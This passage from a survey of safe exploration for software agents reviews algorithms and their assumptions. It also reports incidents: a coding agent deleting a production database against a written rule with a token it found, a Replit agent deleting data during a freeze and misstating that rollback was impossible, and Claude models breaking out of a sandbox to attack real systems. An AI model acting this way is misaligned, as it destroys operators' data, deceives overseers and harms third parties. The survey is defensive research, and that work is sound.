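The last reduction works because the agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them and the bound holds for every admissible payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities, which limits how far the agent's distribution over states can drift from the mentor's. They then split the regret into a part from being in worse states and a part from taking worse actions, and bound each.

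Both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million steps, this expression is about 32,000 at n = 1 and 534,000 at n = 10. The agent doesn't need restarts, a safe seed or a model of the transitions, but it must know the class of policies the mentor belongs to. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must also observe the full state and measure distances perfectly, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

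In the worker service, suppose the mentor has said "add" at 3 workers and the agent now considers adding at 4. The distance between the two states is 1, which exceeds the threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), so the agent asks and the mentor can say "keep". If the encoding placed the two states closer together than the threshold, the agent would add the fifth worker without asking.

The benchmark also limits the agent. If the mentor always stays at 4, an agent with zero regret will too, even when migrating would earn more. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy for finite MDPs in which the agent can approach the best reward even with a suboptimal mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

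### Policies as prior knowledge

A mentor has to be available during the run. An operator can instead supply the knowledge beforehand as a cautious policy, as with the baselines under a cost cap. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach to continuous states and actions, where the agent cannot count visits to each state. Its algorithm, SOOPER, gets the cautious policy from old data or a simulator.

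At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its preferred action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the cap, the agent takes the action; otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. For example, if the cap is 1 and the cost so far is 0.3, the agent takes the action when the estimate is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8. S-OPS instead chooses between the baseline and the new policy once, at the start of the episode.

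The agent plans in a learned model where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would earn, so the agent learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the cap in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the dynamics are regular enough.

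In one test, SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, it roughly doubled the reward over five repeated experiments and kept average cost within the cap throughout. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. The result is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't confirm that the conditions of the proof held.

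Those conditions include restarts, Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics. The condition on the cautious policy is stronger than the one on a baseline in a finite MDP. The policy must meet the cap under every initially plausible model. Its future cost must also be no higher than that of the best allowed policy from every state, including states it would never reach on its own. An operator's records of a policy that keeps 3 workers give no evidence of what it would cost to follow that policy starting with 5 workers.

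## Testing the assumptions against live software systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. Most of these agents use none of the algorithms described above, and most do not learn by reinforcement learning while in use. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that repeated training is costly and complex, so most run as frozen models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Any information such an agent gains while working goes into its context, the text it reads before each action.

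Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, cite recent systems that do update weights in deployment, and compare weight updates with adaptation through context on 109 tasks with a small model. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Agents with past attempts in their context looked up less about the environment, but they also often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task.

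An agent with frozen weights still explores when it runs a command whose effect it does not know. It is then like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover at the rim of a crater, but without the return constraint. Adding such a constraint would help only if its assumptions hold in the system where the agent works.

### Known transitions

SafeMDP and its successors require knowledge of where every action leads. For software, an operator might try to get this from a dependency graph, which records which components call or read which others. A coding agent usually runs only the tests in the repository it edits, so a change can pass them all and still break a service elsewhere. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, tested how well the usual static analysis, which flags every component the graph connects to a change, predicts which components will break. On synthetic systems it scored an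 F1 of 0.431, where F1 combines missed breaks and false alarms and 1 is perfect. A language model that they trained on the results of executed changes scored 0.571.

Neither number is close to what a known transition function would give. Part of the error comes from couplings missing from the graph. Su and colleagues also show that any predictor given only the graph and the change has a minimum error, because two systems with the same graph can respond differently to the same change.

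The threshold guarantee and the check that the agent can return both fail in live software systems. The expected-cost algorithms still apply because they estimate transitions themselves, but they learn that a change breaks a service by making the change and causing the failure.

### A finite list of states

A server with only twenty on/off settings has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. The regret bound that Zuo and Stradi prove for S-OPS contains the term L·|X|³·|A|/d, where L is the number of steps in an episode, |X| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For this server, |X|³ alone is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

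An episode can lose at most L, so the bound is uninformative until the number of episodes exceeds |X|³·|A|/d. Even if |A|/d were 1, a server running one episode per second would need about 36 billion years to reach that number. The bound may be very loose, but just trying each combination once, for three minutes, would take six years.

The safety part of the guarantee still holds, but the operator no longer has any useful assurance that the agent will improve. The no-worse guarantee has the same problem. With 21 actions (flip one setting, or do nothing) and the tolerances from the 25-state example, the original SPIBB bound requires about 930 billion examples of each state-action pair. Most pairs would never reach even a practical threshold of 20 examples, so the new policy would be the same as the old one almost everywhere.

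The states of real systems are harder to list than those of twenty switches, because they also include the contents of files, database rows and messages. Nobody can list these in advance, and an agent may never see the same full state twice. Engineers who build learning controllers therefore replace the state with a summary. *ARGOS* (2026), a system for scaling services, uses 13 variables, such as processor load, free capacity and recent violations of service targets, and sorts several of them into coarse buckets. Thirteen variables with three values each would still give about 1.6 million combinations. *ARGOS* describes its model as an approximation and makes no "claim of complete observability".

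### Seeing the full state

Every guarantee in the earlier sections counts visits or measurements for each state, so it matters whether the agent knows which state it is in. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a system's state without producing any informative output. In Su and colleagues' model, no one can tell whether a component works until someone runs it.

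An agent's observations can also go out of date before it acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads a record, decides on a change and then writes it, while other programs use the same database. For example, the agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation, the snapshot then fails a new validation, and the agent promotes it anyway. In tests on a PostgreSQL database, Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the check and the write. Writing without any check led to unsafe results in 45.5% of 3,520 trials, and checking before writing gave the same rate. The trials were spread evenly over eleven conditions, and 45.5% is five elevenths, which suggests that the separate check stopped none of the harmful changes. The rate reflects the test's design, so it does not estimate how often this happens in production.

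They also recorded each language model's stated confidence in its proposed action, which separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. This weakens the case for using a model's own confidence as the belief in Moldovan and Abbeel's return guarantee.

Hidden state especially undermines the no-worse guarantee. Suppose engineers delete old storage volumes only after phoning the owner to ask whether anyone still uses them. The logs contain hundreds of deletions without a complaint, but not the phone calls. SPIBB would treat deletion as well tested and could choose it more often than the engineers did.

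### Dynamics that stay the same

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, took the best database settings that existing tuning programs had found for a fixed workload and applied them while the mix of transactions gradually shifted. The settings performed better than the defaults at first but worse after 75 minutes. In another measurement, running a standard benchmark for 33 hours almost tripled the amount of data.

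S-OPS requires fixed transition probabilities and a fixed distribution of costs. SafeMDP is more vulnerable to changes in the system, because it never revokes a state's certification. If a setting left 3 GB of memory free in January, SafeMDP would still classify it as safe in June, when the database is three times as large. After such a change, the threshold and expected-cost guarantees no longer hold. The no-worse guarantee still compares the new policy with the baseline, but only for the system that produced the logs.

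### Similar actions and early warnings

The threshold guarantee relies on neighbouring states having similar safety values. Database settings often behave this way, but not always. *CATune* (2026), a study of database tuning, describes a run of 200 trials over ten settings in which nine configurations failed to start the database. All nine broke a rule of the form "setting A must not exceed setting B". A configuration that just satisfies such a rule can run normally while a neighbour that just breaks it fails to start. Zhang and colleagues saw similarly abrupt failures when existing tuners hung the system twice by allocating more memory than the machine had.

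Shell commands and requests to online services are even harder. Two deletion requests may differ only in an identifier, with one deleting a scratch copy and the other deleting the live data. The requests are almost identical under any text-based distance, so a learner that uses analogies, as ASE does, could certify the dangerous request as safe based on the harmless one. An agent that asks a mentor only about unfamiliar inputs would not ask about the dangerous request if it had already seen the harmless one.

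The threshold guarantee also requires a quantity that the agent can measure while it is still safe and that falls as danger approaches, such as free memory. The existence of a customer table doesn't qualify, because it shows no change until the table is deleted.

Harm may also appear late or in a different place from the change that caused it. Su and colleagues call a failure that the repository's own tests miss a "silent break". If nobody traces the broken service back to the change, the agent records zero cost for it. More trials then narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, and the expected-cost guarantee no longer holds even though every measured cost stays under the cap.

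*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) models the automatic repair of a large online service as a constrained MDP with a cap on risk. The available actions include waiting and escalating to a person. The policy learns only from logged decisions, because executing an untested repair to learn its effect could cause an outage.

### A safe place to start, and a way to start again

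For a database tuner, the vendor's default settings are an obvious safe seed. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is the staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try changes before they reach production, the version customers use. Staging works as a safe seed only if nothing in it gives access to systems outside it. If it contains a password file that also works in production, the agent can reach production in one action, and an operator who does not know about the file will define the seed too broadly.

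The expected-cost guarantee requires a reset after each episode; without one, the known cost of the baseline no longer applies. Su and colleagues restore the starting state after each change when they collect training data, but note that "Deployment has no reset". Backups provide only a partial reset, since they can restore a table but not the hours that customers spent without it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a manager at the security company Rubrik who warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

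### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these assumptions failed at once on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day, before he knew whether the data would be recovered.

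According to Crane, the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when a login credential did not match. Without being asked, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a stored key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes.

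The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which Railway's system carried out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production data and its backups, so both were lost. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

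When asked why it had done this, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. A language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits the sequence of events.

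Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed that the data was recovered, and Cooper said his team restored it within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. The request had gone to an old endpoint that deleted immediately, while the same action on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. That week Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the endpoint. The identical request now has a different result, so this is another example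 of dynamics that change over time.

Three assumptions were wrong before the deletion. The agent assumed the request would affect only staging. Crane did not realize the agent could delete volumes, because he thought the token was for domains. He was also counting on backups that were stored on the volume the agent deleted. A fourth error made the loss seem worse than it was, since for more than a day Crane did not know that a usable copy existed.

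Most of the algorithms in the earlier sections would not have helped if the operator had supplied them with the same beliefs. SafeMDP would have found a way back and allowed the request if its transition function said that the request removes a replaceable staging volume. Moldovan and Abbeel's planner would have allowed it at a return level of 0.98 if it had assigned 99% probability to "staging only". SPIBB is an exception, because if the old policy's logs contained no volume deletions, the count would be zero and the new policy would never delete one. That protection would be lost if someone had pooled production and staging data, since engineers may delete staging volumes every week.

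Many commentators blame access design. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists four failures: a token with more power than its purpose required, no confirmation for destructive requests, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval before irreversible steps. It concludes that if the story has a villain, "it's not the AI". Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that some social media users also said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, to which Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor. He and Railway disagree about whether tokens with narrower permissions were available. Crane wrote that they were not, whereas Abdelwahab says that they existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

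The access argument explains the size of the loss well. If the 48-hour delay had been in place, PocketOS could have cancelled the agent's request. The argument explains less well why an agent with a routine staging task looked for a key and used it in violation of a written rule. Better permissions would have prevented this action, but they depend on someone knowing what every key gives access to, which Crane did not know.

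### Wrong beliefs about the environment

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then appeared to mislead him about whether a rollback would work. Replit reversed the deletion from saved checkpoints, and its spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible. A path back counts toward the return guarantee only if the return policy takes it. Here a path existed, but anyone who relied on the agent's answer would not have used it.

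Agents can also be wrong about whether their surroundings are real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

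Anthropic said in July that the models attacked real targets apparently because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It now thinks that explanation was too simple. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the command outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

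For comparison, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule might start out 99% sure that it is in a simulation. After ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it would be about 91% sure that it was on the real internet.

Changing what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings did not reliably change what it did. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. It stopped trying the original route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

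The return guarantee requires that the agent's beliefs follow the evidence and that its plan follow its beliefs. This model met neither condition, so an operator could not safely use a probability from the model's own text in Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint. The case is extreme in some respects, because the task was to attack something and the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated replication, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

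### Where a small model does fit

The assumptions fare much better when the job is narrow. The tuning system that Zhang and colleagues built, OnlineTune, adjusts the settings of a live database while customers use it. Every three minutes it goes through the following steps:

1. It summarises the current workload and data as a list of features.
2. A Gaussian process, fitted to earlier results under similar conditions, predicts performance for candidate settings close to the best ones so far.
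3. It drops any candidate whose lower confidence bound falls below the performance of the default settings, and any that breaks a rule supplied by database experts.
4. It applies one of the remaining candidates, measures the result and updates the model.

After a run of successes, the tuner widens the neighbourhood it searches. The method is related to SafeMDP, with the default settings as the safe seed, but the tuning problem is not a finite MDP. Zhang and colleagues treat each interval as a separate choice, and the tuner picks a finite set of candidates from a continuous range of settings.

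| Assumption | How far it holds for OnlineTune |
|---|---|
| Known transitions | Not needed, because the model predicts the performance of each setting directly |
| Finite list of states | Only locally, as a set of candidates near the best known settings |
| Full observation | Partly, through measured performance and the workload features |
| Unchanging dynamics | No, but the features let the predictions change with the workload |
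| Similar actions, similar effects | Mostly, with expert rules to catch cliffs such as too much memory |
| Warning before harm | Yes, since performance can fall a little before it falls a lot |
| Safe seed | Yes, the vendor's default settings |
| Restart | Usually, by putting the defaults back, although a hung system needs more |

Existing tuners do badly on a live system. On a fixed workload, 50% to 70% of the settings they tried were worse than the defaults. Compared with the best earlier method, OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations and improved cumulative performance by 14.4% to 165.3%. This is strong evidence that cautious exploration can be worthwhile, but it does not guarantee zero failures. A tuner that chose new settings every three minutes and was wrong 60% of the time would make 288 bad choices a day, and the reported reductions would leave between 1 and 26.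 A business can tolerate many of these, because "unsafe" here means only slower than the defaults.

Later systems use similar ideas. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) keeps its search near the best network settings found so far, because ordinary Bayesian optimisation does not guarantee safety. It enforces the safety limit with a penalty, so the search can still exceed it. *TuxBot* (2026), which uses a language model to tune a running operating system, measures how often performance in a time window falls below that of the default settings. It had the lowest rate of the tuners it compared. Narrowing the search space and then handing control to MLOS, a conventional tuner, left the rate close to that of MLOS alone, so a smaller space does not by itself make exploration safe.

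The closest match to a finite MDP comes from *CSLE* (2026), a platform for automated security management. In one of its problems, a controller decides how many replicas, or running copies, of a service to keep while an attacker disables some of them. The state is the expected number of healthy replicas, from 0 to a maximum, and at each step the controller chooses whether to add one. A maximum of 8 gives 9 states and 18 state-action pairs, about the size of the worker service. The controller must keep the share of time that the service is available above a chosen limit. The transition probabilities come from measurements on a digital twin, a working copy of the system, so the risky trials happen on a copy that engineers can reset. The model assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy. If the attacker changes tactics, the transition probabilities become wrong, though the list of states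 stays correct.

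## Undo, finite models and checks before action in software agents

An agent working in live software may be unable to reverse its actions, faces a large number of possible states and often cannot reliably tell which one it is in. Engineers have tried to solve these problems separately. Some give every action an undo, so that mistakes can be reversed. Others model only the facts that matter for safety, which can make the system small enough to analyse. A newer approach makes the agent check uncertain facts before it takes any action with lasting effects.

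### Committing a change only if nothing got worse

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. The agent's changes become final only after a validation step. Otherwise the system rolls them back or, if it cannot, takes another action to make up for them, as a refund makes up for a charge.

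Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, attach a proof to this idea. Their system, STRATUS, is a group of language-model agents that repair failures in cloud services. It scores the severity of a failure in state s as

μ(s) = w₁·(active alerts) + w₂·(broken service targets) + w₃·(unhealthy machines),

with positive weights, and sets μ to infinity if the whole system is down. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

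1. Save a checkpoint, which is a record of the current state, and note its severity.
2. Run the commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. Keep the result if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise restore the checkpoint.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a repair that moves work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS commits it. Another repair stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, which raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS therefore restores the checkpoint, returning the severity to 15. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds its starting value, because reading does not change the system, a committed repair does not raise the severity, and an aborted one restores the earlier state.

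The STRATUS rule resembles the no-worse guarantee. SPIBB compares expected returns before deployment, so it needs logs, and it allows a tolerance and a failure probability. STRATUS makes the change, measures the result and reverses the change if the severity score rose. It needs no logs, and because its rule has no tolerance, small increases in severity cannot add up over a series of repairs. But it needs an exact undo that works even if the repair has crashed the whole system. It also measures severity only when the repair ends, so it would keep a repair that clears an alert today but fills the disk next week.

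The limit does not apply inside a transaction either. In the example with the faulty version, the severity doubled before the undo. Other agents never see those intermediate values, but customers are affected by them. The proof also assumes that only the agents cause changes, while traffic on a live service varies on its own. If traffic drops during a harmful repair, the severity score may fall and STRATUS will commit the repair.

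There is good but limited evidence that undo helps an agent explore. On 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, STRATUS running the 2024 model GPT-4o solved 69.2% when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It solved 23.1% when it could retry but not undo, and 15.4% with only one attempt per problem. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting the failed components, which worked because the injected faults did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues point out that this may not work on real faults.

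If every action has an exact undo, the return guarantee holds with a return level of 1, because the agent can always reverse its steps. If actions also have fixed results, the recovery assumption behind ordinary regret bounds holds for the states the agent can reach, because the agent can get from any of these states to any other by going back through the starting state. Both results apply only to what the undo restores.

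### Which actions have an undo

STRATUS rejects commands that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is not yet possible for some application data and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi propose a shared vocabulary for the problem. They sort the actions an agent can take through its tools into five classes and have labelled 536 tools from 20 servers.

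| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, with no outsider having seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
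| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS's data turned out to be recoverable, but only Railway could restore it, so for the agent the deletion was at best R3.

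Only 31 of the 203 tools that change anything are in R1. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI help, he agreed with 75 and put 67 tools in a higher class. An undo may therefore cover even fewer tools than the table suggests.

Their experiments also show that an undo can cause damage. In all four test files, an agent edited the file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the agent erased the colleague's work by restoring its saved copy. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's work. If the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, the documented undo for a commit restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

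An action's class can also depend on what came before it. Fetching a web page is harmless unless the agent has just read private data, which it could send out in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore track whether the agent has read data and, if so, treat any tool that can contact the outside as R4. In MDP terms, they add this fact to the state. They replayed recorded runs of one model and found that this rule flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a single action, compared with 18 for a rule that flags only writes. Both rules often interrupt harmless runs. Of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

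An agent can also look for a way back before each action, as SafeMDP does with its returnability test. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches a hand-written list of inverse actions for a sequence that would reverse the proposed call. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or no sequence exists. On simulated customer-service tasks, this check raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and it often lowered the scores of stronger models. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the check prevented. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, whereas SafeMDP's path back is certain if the transition function is correct.

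### Payments, messages and lost replies

A payment is compensable at best, because a refund returns the money but not the days the customer spent without it. A message cannot be undone once someone has read it. A system can only delay when such effects become final.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a delay into the software that runs the agent's tools. Local changes go into a shadow copy, and messages and outside requests wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon examines the whole chain of steps and either releases everything or discards it. This catches harm that no single step reveals, such as when an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team channel. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 of the paper's risky test workflows, while adaptations of existing defences stopped it in 14. The outbox cannot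 help if the agent needs the reply to a message before it can continue, and nothing can roll back a message that Cordon has released.

Network faults can also make an agent repeat an action that has already succeeded. Suppose an agent sends a payment request, the bank carries it out, and the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only an error, and if it tries again, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, to count recoveries only among tasks the agent could do without the fault.

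| | Tasks completed without a fault | Recovered after a lost confirmation, retrying freely | Trials with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.0% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.1% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to the request. A server that has already received the label returns the earlier result and does not act again. A retry then leads to the same state whether or not the original request went through, so the agent does not need to know if it did. With the small models, keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% on a subscription payment and from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer. But keys only work if the server supports them, and only three of the twelve test tasks used a server that did. When Sah and colleagues added support to all twelve, the two 2026 models recovered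 in 97.2% of cases with no duplicates.

Faults in the middle of a multi-step change are much harder to recover from. On four such tasks, free retrying, idempotency keys and a local journal of past calls never led to recovery. Checking the state before retrying led to recovery in 26% of cases, all on one task in which the agent could see how far the change had progressed. All these tests ran in simulated services with a single fault per run, and they did not include the strongest models of 2026. Despite the benchmark's name, Sah and colleagues did not test what happens when the undo itself fails.

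### Shields

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a different approach, shielding, in their survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, November 2025). A shield is a program that uses a finite model of the environment to block unsafe actions. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets the agent choose and replaces any unsafe choice.

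The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, the model needs the drone's position and the wind, but not the temperature or the parcel's address. The agent can still use the omitted details to earn reward.

An absolute guarantee requires treating the environment as an opponent. The calculation starts from the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which all of the agent's actions could lead into the set, until the set stops growing. The shield then blocks any action that could lead into the set.

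Suppose the operator of the worker service marks 5 or more workers as unsafe because of the migration, and a traffic surge at 4 workers can trigger the migration whatever the agent does. State 4 is then in the set, so the shield blocks "add" in state 3. If removing a worker immediately always prevented the migration, state 4 would not be in the set, and the shield would allow only "remove" in that state.

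A shield can also work with probabilities, but then it has to track how much risk the agent has already taken. In the earlier case, each hour of "keep" at 4 workers carries a 2% chance of migration, and the limit is 10% a day. If the shield checks each hour only whether the agent could stay under 10% from then on, it always allows another hour of "keep", since the agent could leave right after it. An agent that stays all day then faces a 38% risk. A shield that counts the risk already taken makes the agent leave after five hours.

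Size is less of an obstacle here than it was for the learning algorithms, because the shield computes over the model and never has to visit the states. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, so a server with twenty on/off settings, which has about a million states, is within reach.

However, the operator has to supply the model, so shielding again assumes that the transitions are known. With a correct model and an absolute shield, the agent never enters an unsafe state, during learning or afterwards. This is stronger than SafeMDP's threshold guarantee, but Könighofer and colleagues stress that it is always relative to the model. The shield cannot protect against a hazard that the model leaves out.

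### Learning the small model from traces

Nobody has a complete model of what a language-model agent will do in a company's systems, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, learn a model from records of the agent's earlier runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, and the answers form the state. In their household example, the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

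ProbGuard counts how often each transition between states occurs and turns the counts into a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unseen ones do not get probability zero. It then uses the chain to compute the probability, from each state, that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

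Unlike a shield's model, the chain includes the agent's own behavior, so its probabilities may no longer apply if the operator switches to a different language model. ProbGuard does not update the chain while the agent runs.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household robot running GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task.

| What ProbGuard did | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
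| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevents most harm, mainly because the agent also gets little work done. Warnings let it do far more work, but the agent can ignore them, and one run in seven still ended badly.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violations. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7, but it has little practical value because ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run at that setting.

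ProbGuard's formal guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 185 to 1,016 runs, and a stronger version that covers all properties of the chain takes up to 100,000 in the household tests. With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a single probability only to about ±0.25. Wang and colleagues say they chose a small number of runs to test usefulness, not to certify the model. Even an exact estimate would not limit how often the agent does harm, since that also depends on what happens after the warning.

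The guarantee also doesn't cover a badly chosen set of questions. Suppose the questions are whether a request deletes a storage volume and whether the task is in staging, and the records contain 1,000 cases where both answers are yes. In 990 of them, the volume belonged only to staging and no harm followed. In the other 10, the volume also held production data, which the deletion destroyed. The chain puts all 1,000 cases in one state and gives each a 99% chance of being safe, so at θ = 0.9 ProbGuard allows the next deletion even if the volume is shared and the loss is certain. More records would make the 99% more precise but wouldn't separate the two cases. Separating them requires adding the question of whether production uses the volume.

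### Checking the facts before committing

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, August 2026) deals with agents that act on outdated or false information. In one example, an agent must delete temporary files and send a completion note. Its memory lists the folder as disposable and the address as approved. But the folder may since have become a link to shared results, and someone may have planted the address. SafeCommit represents such possibilities as "worlds" and allows an action only if it is safe in every world that the evidence has not ruled out. SafeMDP's threshold test follows the same logic by requiring the lowest value in the confidence interval to be safe.

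If no action qualifies, SafeCommit looks for a harmless check that would rule out the worlds that prevent an action from qualifying. Looking up who owns the folder would show whether the deletion is safe, and a directory lookup would show which address is correct. If no useful checks remain, the agent waits, hands the decision to a person or gives up.

SafeCommit uses a calibration step to determine when the evidence has ruled out a world. Akewar and Ranjan score each world by how badly it fits the evidence, then record the true world's score in past cases where the truth is known. With 2,000 cases and a target risk α of 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest recorded score, and SafeCommit discards any world that scores higher. If new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, SafeCommit keeps the true world with probability at least 95%. An action that is safe in every remaining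 world is then unsafe with probability at most α.

This assumes that the true world was initially on the list. If the list omits it with probability β, the bound rises to α + β. Akewar and Ranjan tested both cases on artificial problems with three to six worlds and three actions each, at α = 5%.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Refused to act | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest world | 41.2% | 0% | 58.8% |
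| SafeCommit, no checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit, at most one check | 2.6% | 2.4% | 95.1% |
| SafeCommit, at most two checks | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

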